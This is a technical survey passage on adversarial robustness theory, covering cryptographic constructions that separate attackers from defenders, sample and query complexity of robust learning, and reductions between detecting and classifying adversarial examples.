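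For example, with α = 1% and β = 99%, a puzzle made of 100 formulas requires solutions to 50 of them. About 99 of the formulas have solutions, but an efficient solver that works on each formula separately solves about one.

No such gap can exist if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. An unconditional proof of a gap would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, which is an open problem, so the constructions have to rest on unproven assumptions.

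The converse does not provide one-way functions, and Garg and colleagues left open whether a gap implies them. Cryptography generally needs hard problems that are created along with a known solution, just as whoever creates a public key also knows the private key. The generator in the proof produces formulas that almost certainly have solutions, but it doesn't produce the solutions.

### Whether natural tasks have this property

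The protection comes from a signature that the designers put into the data. Photographs and e-mails don't normally contain one, so the theorem might not apply to them. Garg and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robust learning at all. They added that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its length, so an attacker with limited computation could be much weaker than one with unlimited computation. Some trained classifiers seem to resist the known attacks at distances where nobody can prove that no error exists, and a guarantee restricted to polynomial-time attackers might cover more of these cases.

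The first part of the reply is sound, but the argument from the number of alterations is weak, because inputs from a product distribution also have exponentially many neighbors and polynomial-time attackers still find the errors among them. The attacker fails in the signature task because partial progress is useless. Random completions of an input don't help an attacker forge a signature, whereas on a product distribution they show which changes bring an error closer.

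Results on neural networks do not settle the question. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether a network of a common type has an error within a given distance of an input is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in NP. But this result covers only the worst case. The proof uses networks built to compute logical formulas and does not show how likely training is to produce them. Computational risk concerns typical inputs and trained classifiers, and Marro and Lombardi note that average-case proofs are still very difficult except in special cases.

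Their experiments suggest that the gap is small for some ordinary classifiers. For small networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects, they computed the exact distance to the nearest error and compared it with the best result from seven standard attacks. The attacks overestimated the distance by 2% to 5% on average, so an unlimited attacker would have gained little. Computing exact distances takes a lot of computation, so the experiments provide little evidence about large models.

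As of December 2026, nobody appears to have proved a gap of this kind for a natural learning task. The 2022 paper by Garg and colleagues still listed real-world problems as an open question. The tasks that Gluch and colleagues constructed to separate attackers from defenders are also cryptographic. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses signatures for the opposite purpose, to create errors that an efficient attacker cannot find without the private key, but these errors are also deliberately planted.

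Degwekar and colleagues would be surprised if a natural task, such as classifying images, gave rise to one-way functions or public-key encryption. They were discussing tasks whose robust classifiers are hard to learn, but a similar doubt applies to gaps between attackers, which also require problems that are hard on average.

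## Tasks whose robust classifiers cannot be found efficiently

Computational hardness protects the classifier in the signature task of Garg and colleagues by limiting the attacker, but it can also limit the trainer. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task that has a robust classifier. A modest number of examples contains enough information to find it, but a large family of algorithms would need exponential time to do so. They suggested that real classifiers may be vulnerable because finding robust ones takes too much computation.

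### Four obstacles to robustness

A trainer can fail to produce a robust classifier for four reasons that are easy to confuse. Each has a different remedy.

| Obstacle | Typical cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Inputs with different correct labels lie too close together | Only a weaker attacker |
| One exists but needs too many samples | Many candidates fit the available examples | A larger sample budget |
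| One exists but is too costly to find | The classifier depends on a secret that is hard to extract from the examples | More computation in training, or someone who reveals the secret |
| One exists but is too costly to run | Every robust classifier must solve a hard problem for each input | More computation for each answer |

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed the first three obstacles, along with the possibility that an efficient algorithm exists but nobody has found it yet. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added the computation needed to run the classifier as an obstacle.

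It seems plausible that a robust image classifier exists, because people recognize objects with few errors and small changes rarely fool them. A general shortage of samples is also unlikely to explain the difficulty of finding one, since *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness raises the worst-case number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

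### Learning from averages

Researchers can rarely prove that a problem has no efficient algorithm of any kind, but they can sometimes prove that it has none of a restricted kind. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn used a restriction called the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. In this model, the trainer never sees individual examples. It submits a function that assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and it receives the average of that function over each class, with an error of at most τ. For example, if the function is 1 for images whose first pixel is bright and 0 for all others, the trainer learns the approximate share of such images in each class. After making its queries, the trainer must output a classifier.

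A trainer with real data can answer T queries at precision τ from roughly T/τ² examples, so 100 queries at a precision of 1% take about a million examples. Many standard methods, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent (the usual way to train neural networks), fit the model because they use the data only through averages. Nearest-neighbor classification does not fit, because it compares a new input with individual examples.

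### Two classes hidden in noise

The 2018 task uses two distributions on a line that have similar low-order moments but hardly overlap. In a small example, distribution A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. Distribution B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like the standard normal distribution, yet every value of A is more than 0.7 from every value of B.

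With more points, the two distributions can match the first m moments of the normal distribution, while the gap between their values shrinks only to about 1/√m. A little added noise turns each point into a narrow peak. The designer then generates inputs with d coordinates as follows:

1. Choose k perpendicular directions at random and keep them secret.
2. Draw the input's position along each secret direction from A if the label is 0 and from B if it is 1.
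3. Draw its position along all other directions from the standard normal distribution.
4. Append one more coordinate, which is 0 for label 0 and a small number ρ for label 1.

Anyone who knows the secret directions can check whether the input's positions along them fit A or B and take a majority vote. To change the outcome, an attacker has to shift a large share of the k positions by about 1/√m each, a total Euclidean distance of about √(k/m). Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn can make this distance any constant, or let it grow almost as fast as √(log d). A typical input has length √d, so the tolerated perturbation is still small by comparison. At d = 10,000, √(log d) is about 3 and √d is 100, though the actual distances also depend on constant factors.

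The designer chooses the set of directions from a finite list, so a trainer with unlimited time can compare every candidate set with the data. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, so on the order of d examples are enough.

A trainer that learns from averages needs at least 2^(d^c) queries for some constant c > 0. This holds even if τ is exponentially small, a precision that no polynomial number of examples could provide. A query is informative only if it is closely aligned with the secret directions. Otherwise, because the moments match, its average is almost exactly what pure normal noise would give. The list contains exponentially many sets of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another, so one query can align with only a tiny fraction of them.

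The appended coordinate makes ordinary learning trivial, since a classifier can read the label from it. An attacker can erase this coordinate by moving the input a distance of ρ. To build a classifier that withstands this small change, the trainer has to find the secret directions.

The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it covers only statistical query algorithms. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gives an algorithm outside this class for data with one secret direction, where the peaks form thin parallel layers. If the layers are exponentially thin, the algorithm finds the direction in polynomial time from 2d examples. The layers in the 2018 task are only polynomially thin, so the algorithm does not apply to it.

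In *Continuous LWE* (2020), Bruna, Regev and colleagues gave evidence that the problem is hard for all efficient algorithms. They studied a close variant with equally spaced layers and proved that an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating worst-case problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) linked the variant to learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations that underlies many encryption schemes. According to *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (2025), the variant is also hard if a standard lattice problem is hard for ordinary computers.

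### A stronger version from pseudorandom generators

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues increased the tolerated perturbation and based the hardness on a cryptographic assumption. They used a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from a random one. In their simplest task, inputs labeled 1 are outputs of a generator that turns n/2 bits into n bits, and inputs labeled 0 are random strings of n bits.

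A robust classifier exists because the outputs are sparse. With n = 10,000, there are at most 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings, and at most 2⁴⁶⁹⁰ strings lie within 1,000 bits of any given output. A random string is therefore within 1,000 bits of some output with probability at most 2⁻³¹⁰. A classifier that returns 1 whenever the input is within 500 bits of some output, and 0 otherwise, remains correct after up to 500 bit flips on practically every input.

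Bubeck, Lee and colleagues measure perturbations by Euclidean distance. The same spacing then allows a perturbation of length 15, while a typical input has length about 71. Both lengths grow in proportion to √n, so the perturbation stays the same fraction of the input's length as n grows.

We know what this classifier should do, but running it takes too much computation because every known method compares the input with an enormous number of the generator's outputs. Any efficient classifier that did noticeably better than guessing would distinguish those outputs from random strings.

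Bubeck, Lee and colleagues use a generator with a trapdoor to make a classifier that is fast to run but hard to find. The trapdoor is a secret that lets its holder recognize which strings the generator produced. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator uses a number N, the product of two secret primes. In the form Degwekar and colleagues describe, it starts from a random square and repeatedly squares the current number, keeping the remainder after division by N each time. It outputs one bit of each remainder, such as whether it is odd, and the last remainder in full.

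For example, let N be 77, the product of 7 and 11. Starting from 4, the remainders are 16, 25, 9 and 4, so the output is 0, 1, 1 and the number 4. Modulo 77, 4 has the square roots 2, 9, 68 and 75, but only 9 is itself a square. Anyone who knows the factors can therefore go back from 4 to 9, 25 and 16 and check the bits. For a large N, the output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the factors, assuming that it is hard to tell which numbers are squares modulo N.

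As before, an additional label bit makes ordinary classification easy. Suppose an efficient trainer could nevertheless produce a robust classifier. The following procedure would then test whether an unknown string y came from the generator:

1. Create training data from random strings with label bit 0 and generator outputs with label bit 1. This requires N but not its factors.
2. Run the trainer on these data to obtain a classifier h.
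3. Put a 0 in front of y and apply h.

If y is random, the result is an ordinary input labeled 0, and h almost always outputs 0. If y came from the generator, the result is an input labeled 1 with its label bit flipped, and a robust h almost always outputs 1. The procedure would break the generator, so no efficient trainer can produce a classifier that is robust to even a single flipped bit.

Degwekar and colleagues found a gap in one part of the result, because the factors help only if the string is intact. If bits are flipped, the classifier has to try every combination of positions, which for three flips in 10,000 bits means about 170 billion attempts. The efficient classifier is therefore known to tolerate only a constant number of flips. When Degwekar and colleagues wrote in 2019, it was an open problem in number theory whether the factors could help with more flips. For large perturbations,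 the original task has a robust classifier that no efficient trainer can find, but this classifier may also take too much computation to run. Adding an error-correcting code to the construction fixes this problem.

### Separating the cost of finding from the cost of running

Degwekar and colleagues constructed tasks for each kind of computational difficulty. To make a robust classifier hard to find, they used a pseudorandom function, which depends on a secret key and whose values look random to anyone without it. Each input starts with its label, followed by an encoding of both a random string x and one more bit. That bit is the function's value at x if the label is 0 and the opposite bit if the label is 1.

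A classifier that has the key can decode the message, compute the function and recover the label even if an attacker flips up to one eighth of the encoded bits. An efficiently trained classifier without the key can only guess once the attacker overwrites the displayed label. This separation requires only that one-way functions exist.

Every robust classifier takes too much computation to run if the pseudorandom function is replaced with one that no efficient algorithm can predict better than by guessing. Almost every function is of this kind, so this separation needs no unproven assumption. The construction also works for finer distinctions than whether a classifier runs in polynomial time. If circuits of size S cannot predict a function but larger circuits can compute it, the corresponding task has no robust classifier of size S but has a larger one. Examples may be hard to generate, but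 assuming that one-way permutations exist avoids this problem.

Another pair of tasks has no displayed label. Inputs labeled 0 are codewords of a random-looking linear code, and inputs labeled 1 are codewords with every bit inverted. A trainer can learn the code from examples by Gaussian elimination and can also generate new examples. The attacker flips bits at random and needs no access to the model. Under the learning parity with noise assumption, efficient algorithms cannot distinguish these corrupted codewords from random strings.

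The number of flips determines which obstacle arises. If the attacker flips a constant share of the bits, Degwekar and colleagues assume that even unlimited advance study of the code would not lead to an efficient classifier. Robust classifiers then take too much computation to run. If the attacker flips only about √m of m bits, the designer can build secret checks into the code, each involving few bits. The flips change the results of at most a third of the checks, so a majority vote still recovers the label. This classifier is fast, but an efficient trainer cannot find the checks it relies on.

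### The win-win theorem

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, which they call a win-win result: if a robust classifier exists but one efficient attacker defeats every efficiently trained classifier, that failure provides a cryptographic tool. The proof compares the attacker's altered inputs from class 0 with those from class 1. The robust classifier tells them apart with at most 10% error, so the two distributions are very different. But no efficient algorithm can tell them apart reliably, because such an algorithm would be a successful robust learner. Any two distributions with these properties can be used to construct one-way functions, provided that samples are easy to generate. The separation without unproven assumptions does not meet this condition, so it does not prove that one-way functions exist.

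The setup also resembles public-key encryption. A sender could encrypt a bit by drawing an example from the corresponding class and applying the attack, and the holder of the robust classifier could decrypt it. But the sender needs a supply of fresh examples, and the receiver needs a way to create a task together with its robust classifier, neither of which is available for a natural task such as recognizing animals.

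The theorem does not cover the more common situation in which an attacker tailors the attack to each classifier. Degwekar and colleagues could not derive one-way functions from failure against tailored attacks, which is a weaker kind of failure. Real networks could therefore be hard to make robust without that difficulty being useful for cryptography.

### Whether hardness explains the weakness of real networks

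The constructions prove that a lack of computation can by itself rule out robustness, but not that it does so for natural data such as photographs or speech. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn called a hardness proof for natural data the most important open question. Their case for it rested partly on the poor record of defenses. In 2018, the best defense they knew of correctly classified fewer than half of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, under tiny perturbations. Ordinary classifiers scored above 95% without an attack.

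Image recognition also differs from the constructed tasks, in which no efficiently trained classifier can do noticeably better than guessing under attack. In that record, the defense did much better than the 10% accuracy that guessing among ten categories would give. If hardness plays a part in image recognition, it probably limits the robustness that training can achieve rather than preventing it. Degwekar and colleagues took the optimistic view that natural tasks with robust classifiers also have efficient ways to find them, which researchers have yet to discover.

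*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) supports this view for one simple family of tasks. A halfspace labels inputs according to which side of a flat boundary they lie on. The standard efficient learner outputs a polynomial that can be accurate yet have a boundary close to a large share of inputs. Lange and Vasilyan first restrict the search to polynomials whose answers rarely change under random noise. They then smooth the result by changing a point's label if too many random nearby points have the other label. For bell-shaped and similar distributions, this takes about as much time and as many examples as ordinary learning. Both are d raised to a power of about 1/ε², where d is the number of input dimensions and ε is the tolerated excess error, so the method is efficient only for fixed ε. Halfspaces are also far simpler than the rules needed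 to classify photographs.

Networks can also be vulnerable when no hard learning task is involved. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) recounts proofs that fully connected networks with random weights have adversarial examples at a distance of about 1/√d of the input's norm, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of input coordinates. Ignoring those factors, that is around 1% for 10,000 coordinates. Following the gradient can find these examples, at least under some conditions on the network's shape. The networks are untrained, so the weakness must come from their structure. Training could remove or preserve it, so the proofs do not show whether trained networks have the same weakness.

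Even when the task is easy, the training method can be too slow to find the most robust classifier. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training points, −1 and 1, which have different labels. The most robust classifier puts the boundary at 0, halfway between them. Gradient descent converges to this boundary, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t. Halving the distance that remains after 1,000 steps takes a million steps, and halving it again takes a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to be no faster, though their proof covers only this one. A trainer in this position could use an enormous amount of computation on gradient descent and still fall short of a solution that a different algorithm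 would find at once.

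## How many examples robust training needs and how many queries an attack needs

Having too few examples can prevent a trainer from learning a robust classifier, even with unlimited computation. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a task with very simple data. One labeled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as the square root of the number of input coordinates.

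### The Gaussian example

Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average input is θ for class +1 and −θ for class −1, where θ is a vector with d coordinates and a length of about √d. Each input x is yθ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The trainer does not know θ. The attacker may change each coordinate of x by up to ε.

The trainer averages the products yx over n examples, which gives θ plus noise with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. The classifier uses this average as a list of weights and outputs the sign of the weighted sum of the input's coordinates. If the weights are rescaled to have length 1, two facts determine its error:

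- On natural inputs, the weighted sum points toward the correct label by √d/√(1 + σ²/n) on average, with standard deviation σ.
- The attacker shifts each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the sum by at most ε√d, and by about 0.8ε√d if the weights look normally distributed.

With one example and a large σ, the average is about √d/σ, which is √d/σ² standard deviations. The second figure stays constant as d grows if σ grows as d^(1/4), so one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. To withstand the attack, the trainer also needs 1/√(1 + σ²/n) to exceed 0.8ε. For small ε, this requires n to be at least about 0.64ε²σ², which grows as ε²√d.

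Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 6.5, ε is 0.5, and the coordinates of θ come from a standard normal distribution. By this report's calculation, a classifier trained on one example has a sum that averages 2.3 standard deviations above zero, which gives an error of about 1%. The attacker lowers the sum by 6.1 standard deviations and makes nearly every answer wrong, although the change to each coordinate is small compared with the noise. Training on 19 examples reduces the error under attack to about 1%. If d is 100 million and σ is 65, one example still gives an ordinary error of about 1%, but reaching that error under attack takes about 870 examples.

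The theorems have stricter conditions. One example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1% with high probability if σ is at most about d^(1/4)/11. If σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, 64ε²√d examples are enough for an error of at most 1% under attack. For smaller ε, one example is enough.

A better algorithm cannot remove the need for more data. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if θ comes from a standard normal distribution and n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d), every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is about the same as guessing. With 100 million coordinates, this means 7 examples are too few. The proof leaves a wide gap between 7 and 870, but both numbers grow as √d, ignoring the logarithm.

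The proof starts with the best estimate of θ given the training examples, a vector μ. Given those examples, new inputs of classes +1 and −1 are normally distributed around μ and −μ. If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Computing μ requires the training examples but not the classifier, so the same shift works against every learning algorithm.

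### How much depends on the data

Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are each +1 or −1. Each coordinate agrees with the class vector with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier needs many more to be robust. If ε is below 1, adding a simple nonlinear step that rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 removes the need for these extra examples, because the rounding undoes the attack.

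This explains some results on real images. MNIST's images of handwritten digits consist mostly of black and white pixels, and adding a rounding step to the network sharply reduced the number of examples needed for robustness. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have many intermediate colors.

On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked images classified the whole training set correctly under attack. On new images, it was right about 87% of the time without an attack and 47% with one. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that the dataset might be too small to train a standard network robustly. The gap between training and new images under attack fits this explanation, but it does not rule out a computational obstacle, because a network can memorize examples of a task that it cannot learn efficiently.

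### Unlabeled examples

Much of the additional data does not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for the Gaussian task using self-training, which has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the few labeled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of natural, unlabeled inputs.
3. Train the final classifier on these inputs and their estimated labels.

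The method works even if many estimated labels are wrong. If a third are wrong, they cancel half of the correct ones, and the average of the products is about θ/3 plus noise. The factor of 1/3 does not change the sign of the weighted sum, and the noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

Carmon and colleagues scale the task so that n₀ labeled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most one third. With labeled data alone, their bound for an error of 0.1% under attack is 4ε²√(dn₀) examples. With self-training, n₀ labeled and 288ε²√(dn₀) unlabeled examples are enough. The proven total is 72 times as large, but the number of labels no longer grows with d. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a similar result for Schmidt and colleagues' original version of the task, with a single labeled example and on the order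 of ε²√d unlabeled ones. In these tasks, robustness therefore adds almost nothing to the sample budget K, which counts only labeled examples.

The unlabeled inputs have to come from the right distribution. If only a tenth of them are relevant and the rest are noise, self-training needs about 100 times as many in total.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images from the internet to the 50,000 labeled images of CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images. The final training step has to include attacks, since ordinary self-training on the same images gave 0% accuracy under attack. On photographs of house numbers, replacing the estimated labels with the true ones improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. Uesato and colleagues reached 54.1% under a weaker attack with 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled CIFAR-10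 images. Labeling all 36,000 images gave 55.5%, and the 4,000 labeled images alone gave 32.5%.

### Why the best classifier may lie outside the class

The Gaussian result concerns one distribution. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that for any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension, a finite number of examples is enough for robust learning on every distribution, whatever changes the attacker may make. But for some classes, the trainer must be allowed to output a classifier outside the class, which is called improper learning.

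A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose there are 200 natural inputs, all with correct label 1. For every choice of 100 of them, the class contains one classifier that resists attacks on exactly those 100. Each of the other 100 inputs has an altered version that only this classifier mislabels as 0. The VC dimension is only 1, because no two classifiers label the same point 0.

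Now suppose the data come from 100 of the inputs, and the trainer has seen 50 of these. If it has to choose a classifier from the class, it must guess which of the remaining 150 inputs also occur. Whichever classifier it picks will be vulnerable on about 33 of the 100 inputs on average. But a majority vote of any three classifiers from the class is always right, because at most one of them errs on any given point. The vote always outputs 1, which no classifier in the class does. As the set of inputs grows, a trainer restricted to the class needs more and more examples, without limit, while the VC dimension stays at 1.

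The number of examples in the 2019 proof can be exponential in the VC dimension, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023). *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) reduces this to a linear number by training many classifiers on random subsets of the data and combining their predictions by vote, a method called bagging.

These results are compatible with the Gaussian example. Linear classifiers with d weights have VC dimension d, so on the hardest distributions even ordinary learning needs examples in proportion to d. The Gaussian task is unusually easy for ordinary learning, and robust learning loses part of that advantage.

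### A threshold for conjunctions

Whether robust learning is feasible can depend on how many bits the attacker may flip. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) shows this for monotone conjunctions, rules that output 1 if every bit in a secret set is 1. When inputs are n uniformly random bits, polynomially many examples are enough for robust learning if the attacker can flip at most on the order of log n bits, but not if the number of flips grows faster than log n.

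Suppose the attacker may flip 20 bits and the secret set contains 40. A random input has label 1 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so a trainer with a million examples almost certainly sees only the label 0 and learns nothing about the set. But more than half the time, a random input has at least 20 ones in the secret set, and the attacker can then turn the set's remaining bits into ones, which makes the correct label 1. If the classifier labels the altered input 0, it is wrong. If it labels the input 1, it would almost certainly be wrong had the secret set consisted of 40 other bits, and the trainer cannot rule that out from the examples.

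If the attacker can flip 5 bits and the set has 10 bits, about one input in 1,000 has label 1, so a few thousand examples are enough to identify the set. In general, if the set is twice as large as the attack budget b, one input in 4^b has label 1, and 4^b is polynomial in n only if b is at most on the order of log n.

This result depends on comparing the classifier's answer with the correct label of the altered input. If the answer were compared with the original input's label instead, a classifier that always outputs 0 would almost never be wrong in the 40-bit example.

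### Flagging inputs does not save data

A defender might hope to need fewer examples if it only has to detect attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proves that the saving is at most a factor of two in the size of the perturbation. Suppose a detector labels natural inputs correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered input within distance ε of them. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that always answers and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

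1. Run the detector on the input, and output its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for any input that it accepts, and output the label of that input.

The search always succeeds because the original input is within ε/2 of the altered input and the detector accepts it. Any input that the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, so it is within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label.

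A similar procedure turns a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 into a detector for changes of up to ε. The detector rejects every input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. This includes natural inputs on which the classifier is vulnerable, so the detector's ordinary accuracy can be lower.

Neither procedure changes the training, so both preserve the number of examples. If robust classification at distance ε needs a certain number of examples, as in the Gaussian task, detection at distance 2ε needs at least as many. But the search may take far too much computation for a neural network, so proofs that robust classifiers are computationally hard to find do not carry over to detectors.

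Tramèr used the reduction to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported accuracy of 75% against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. It is more likely that the attacks used in testing were too weak than that such a classifier exists, though one could. Most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to them.

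### When more examples stop helping

In the Gaussian task, a trainer with enough data can make the error under attack very small. This is impossible if the correct label is uncertain near the boundary between the classes, because an attacker can push nearby inputs across it. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) determined how much of the error comes from a lack of data and how much from the attack.

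In this setting, inputs lie in a d-dimensional unit cube, with a density bounded above and below, and an attacker may move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. The probability that the label is 1 varies smoothly with the input, and β measures how smoothly. For β = 1, the probability changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. Another parameter, α, limits how many inputs are ambiguous. The share of inputs for which the probability is within t of one half is at most on the order of t^α.

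The minimax rate is the error of the best possible method on the hardest distribution that meets these conditions. Zhang and colleagues measure how far the error under attack exceeds the lowest error possible without an attack. If αβ is below 1 and the smoothness is the same in all directions, this excess is on the order of

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

More examples reduce only the term with n. The term with r remains even if the trainer knows the distribution exactly. If the more likely label switches within some interval, a classifier that ignores the switch is wrong there more often than necessary, but one that follows it lets the attacker push inputs within distance r of the boundary across it. The best classifier therefore follows the switch only when the interval is long.

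For β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = 0.01, the attack term is about 0.03, ignoring constant factors. The data term falls to that level at about 1,000 examples in one dimension and about a trillion in ten. When inputs have many coordinates, a shortage of data can therefore remain the main problem even with very large training sets.

If smoothness differs between directions, the attack term depends on the least smooth direction, while the data term depends on an average over all directions. Zhang and colleagues also prove that for some attack sizes, no method achieves the best rate both with and without an attack. With d = 1, the same α and β, and r = 1/√n, a classifier that achieves the best rate without an attack has excess error of order n^(−1/3) under attack, instead of n^(−3/8). At a million examples, this makes the excess error about 1.8 times as large, again ignoring constants.

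### How many queries an attacker needs

An attacker with only black-box access to the model may also lack information. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) limits the attacker's queries but not its computing time. The attacker knows the data distribution, the correct rule and the training algorithm, but not the training examples. After its queries, it must commit to one rule for altering all inputs. The query complexity is the smallest number of yes-or-no queries that lets the attacker cause, for 99% of training sets, at least half the errors that an attacker with full access could cause.

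The lower bound on queries comes from a counting argument. An attacker that makes q queries can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so it chooses among at most 2^q rules. Let s be the highest probability, over the random training set, that any single rule succeeds. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most 2^q·s, so it needs at least log₂(0.99/s) queries to succeed with probability 99%. If s is one in a million, for example, it needs at least 20 queries.

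Głuch and Urbanke describe this as a bound in terms of the entropy of the decision boundary. The entropy is high if the boundary varies so much between training sets that no fixed rule works for many of them. They compare two methods on a task whose classes lie on two parallel line segments:

- **Nearest neighbor.** The classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its errors depend on random local gaps in the data, so knowing one stretch of the boundary reveals little about distant ones. An attacker who wants to come close to the results of full access needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples.
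- **A straight line.** The attacker can locate two points on the boundary by binary search and draw the line through them. The number of queries does not grow with the training set.

A high query complexity does not make a classifier better. On the same task, a support vector machine, which places the line midway between the closest examples of the two classes, has no errors within the attacker's reach once the training set is large enough. The nearest-neighbor classifier has such errors, but mapping them takes many queries. An attacker who needs only one error could search around a single input, which may take far fewer queries.

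Accuracy also provides some protection. Suppose a classifier has ordinary error δ and an attacker with full access can raise the error to η. Suppose also that, for any input within the attacker's reach, at most a fraction Cδ of training sets produce a classifier that gets it wrong. The attacker then needs at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)) queries to raise the error to η. In an earlier experiment on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, a network had an estimated error of 10⁻²⁰, which an attack could raise to one half. If C is 1, the bound is about 64 queries. Halving the ordinary error adds only one query to the bound, so this guarantee is weak against an attacker who can send thousands of queries to a public service.

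A defender can also add entropy deliberately. Głuch and Urbanke describe a randomized procedure that works with any classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error. The number of queries it guarantees an attack will need is on the order of the distance between the classes divided by the product of √d and the perturbation size, where d is the number of coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, a guarantee of 100 queries covers only perturbations up to about one ten-thousandth of the distance between the classes.

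## Learning tasks where the attack or the defense can be written down

For a few learning tasks, researchers have written down in full either a transferable attack or a defense. A transferable attack has to fool every defender within the budget, using inputs that don't stand out from natural ones. Either condition is easy to meet alone. An attacker can avoid standing out by forwarding natural inputs, or cause many errors by sending strange inputs with unknowable answers.

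### A public-key task

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch and colleagues meet both conditions with ordinary public-key encryption. The task designer generates a public and a secret key. A natural input consists of the public key, a random bit and an encryption of the same bit. The correct label is the encrypted bit. A model that copies the unencrypted bit therefore makes no errors on natural inputs, and a trainer can write this model down without seeing any examples.

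If the displayed bit and the encrypted bit differ, the encrypted one still determines the correct label. The attacker uses this as follows:

1. Draw one natural example and copy its public key.
2. Toss two coins.
3. Display the result of the first toss and encrypt the result of the second.

The two bits disagree half the time, so the displayed bit no longer carries information about the label. An attacker who always displayed the wrong bit would fail, because a defender could answer with the opposite bit.

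Every polynomial-size defender gets these inputs wrong with probability at least one half minus a negligible amount. On a task with two labels, no attack can force every defender to an error rate above one half, because random guessing is right half the time.

The proof shows that a successful defender could be used to break the encryption. Given an encrypted bit, a codebreaker displays a random bit next to it, passes the input to the defender and uses the defender's answer as its own. If the defender did noticeably better than guessing, so would the codebreaker. A similar argument applies to flagging. Suppose a defender flags the attacker's inputs one percentage point more often than natural ones. Then, for at least one value of the displayed bit, the defender's flag rate differs by at least two points between encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1, which would also be enough to break the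 encryption.

The codebreaker can supply any examples that the defender requests, because anyone with the public key can encrypt random bits. A larger sample budget doesn't help the defender, because it could produce the extra examples itself. The defender is limited only by computing time, and with unlimited time it could find the secret key by exhaustive search and answer every input correctly. The attacker needs just one encryption and never uses the secret key, since it knows which bit it encrypted.

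### Extending any classification task

The same idea works for any classification task, such as diagnosing lung scans. A natural input consists of a public key, a scan and an encryption of 0. The correct label is the diagnosis, reversed if the encrypted bit is 1. Natural inputs keep their original labels because their encrypted bit is always 0, so the extended task is learnable exactly when the original one is.

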